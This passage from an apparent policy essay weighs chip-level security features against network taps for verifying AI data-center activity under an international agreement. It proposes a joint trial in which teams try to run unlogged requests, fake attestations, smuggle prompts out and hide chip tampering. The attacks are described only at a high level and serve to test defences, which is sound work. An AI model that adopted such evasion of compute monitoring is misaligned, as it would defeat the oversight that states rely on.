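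Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They acknowledge that untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for security features in AI chips, but think open designs, better scanning and devices vetted by both sides could eventually overcome it. They also think chip features could eventually give inspectors the smallest margin of error when checking claims about a chip's work, an advantage over taps.

Arms control offers some support for simple devices. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype for confirming nuclear warheads that used the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. Nobody in 1975 had a reason to sabotage it for a warhead inspection decades later, and experts can examine the whole circuit. But the 6502 is far too slow to hash a data center's traffic. For hashing, Cankaya would use reconfigurable chips with fixed, minimal logic,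 and he knows of no commercial product that does this fast enough.

His design is also more complex than its glass parts suggest. Before a tap can hash anything, a sophisticated signal processor has to turn light into bits. Securing such processors takes national security agencies years, even when only their own government has to trust them. The case for simple devices therefore holds only if each state can secure its own small devices and if guards and sealed rooms can contain the complex ones.

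A joint trial could test both approaches. The two states would install taps and a sealed room around a few hundred AI chips in a working data center. One team would try to run unlogged requests and fake attestations, while another tried to smuggle prompts out through the inspectors' equipment. Separately, a factory would hide changes in some of a batch of security chips, and inspectors would try to find them by scanning a random sample. The case for shared silicon would become much stronger if the scans reliably found the changes and the taps failed, while Cankaya would have the better argument if the taps worked and the scans failed.

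If 300 independent attempts to evade the taps all failed, the states could be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. They could be much less sure about kinds of attack nobody had tried. An intelligence agency with a working attack would have good reason to withhold it from the trial and let its rival install the system. The states would therefore have to keep testing after installation, by removing devices at random and sending them to laboratories on both sides.
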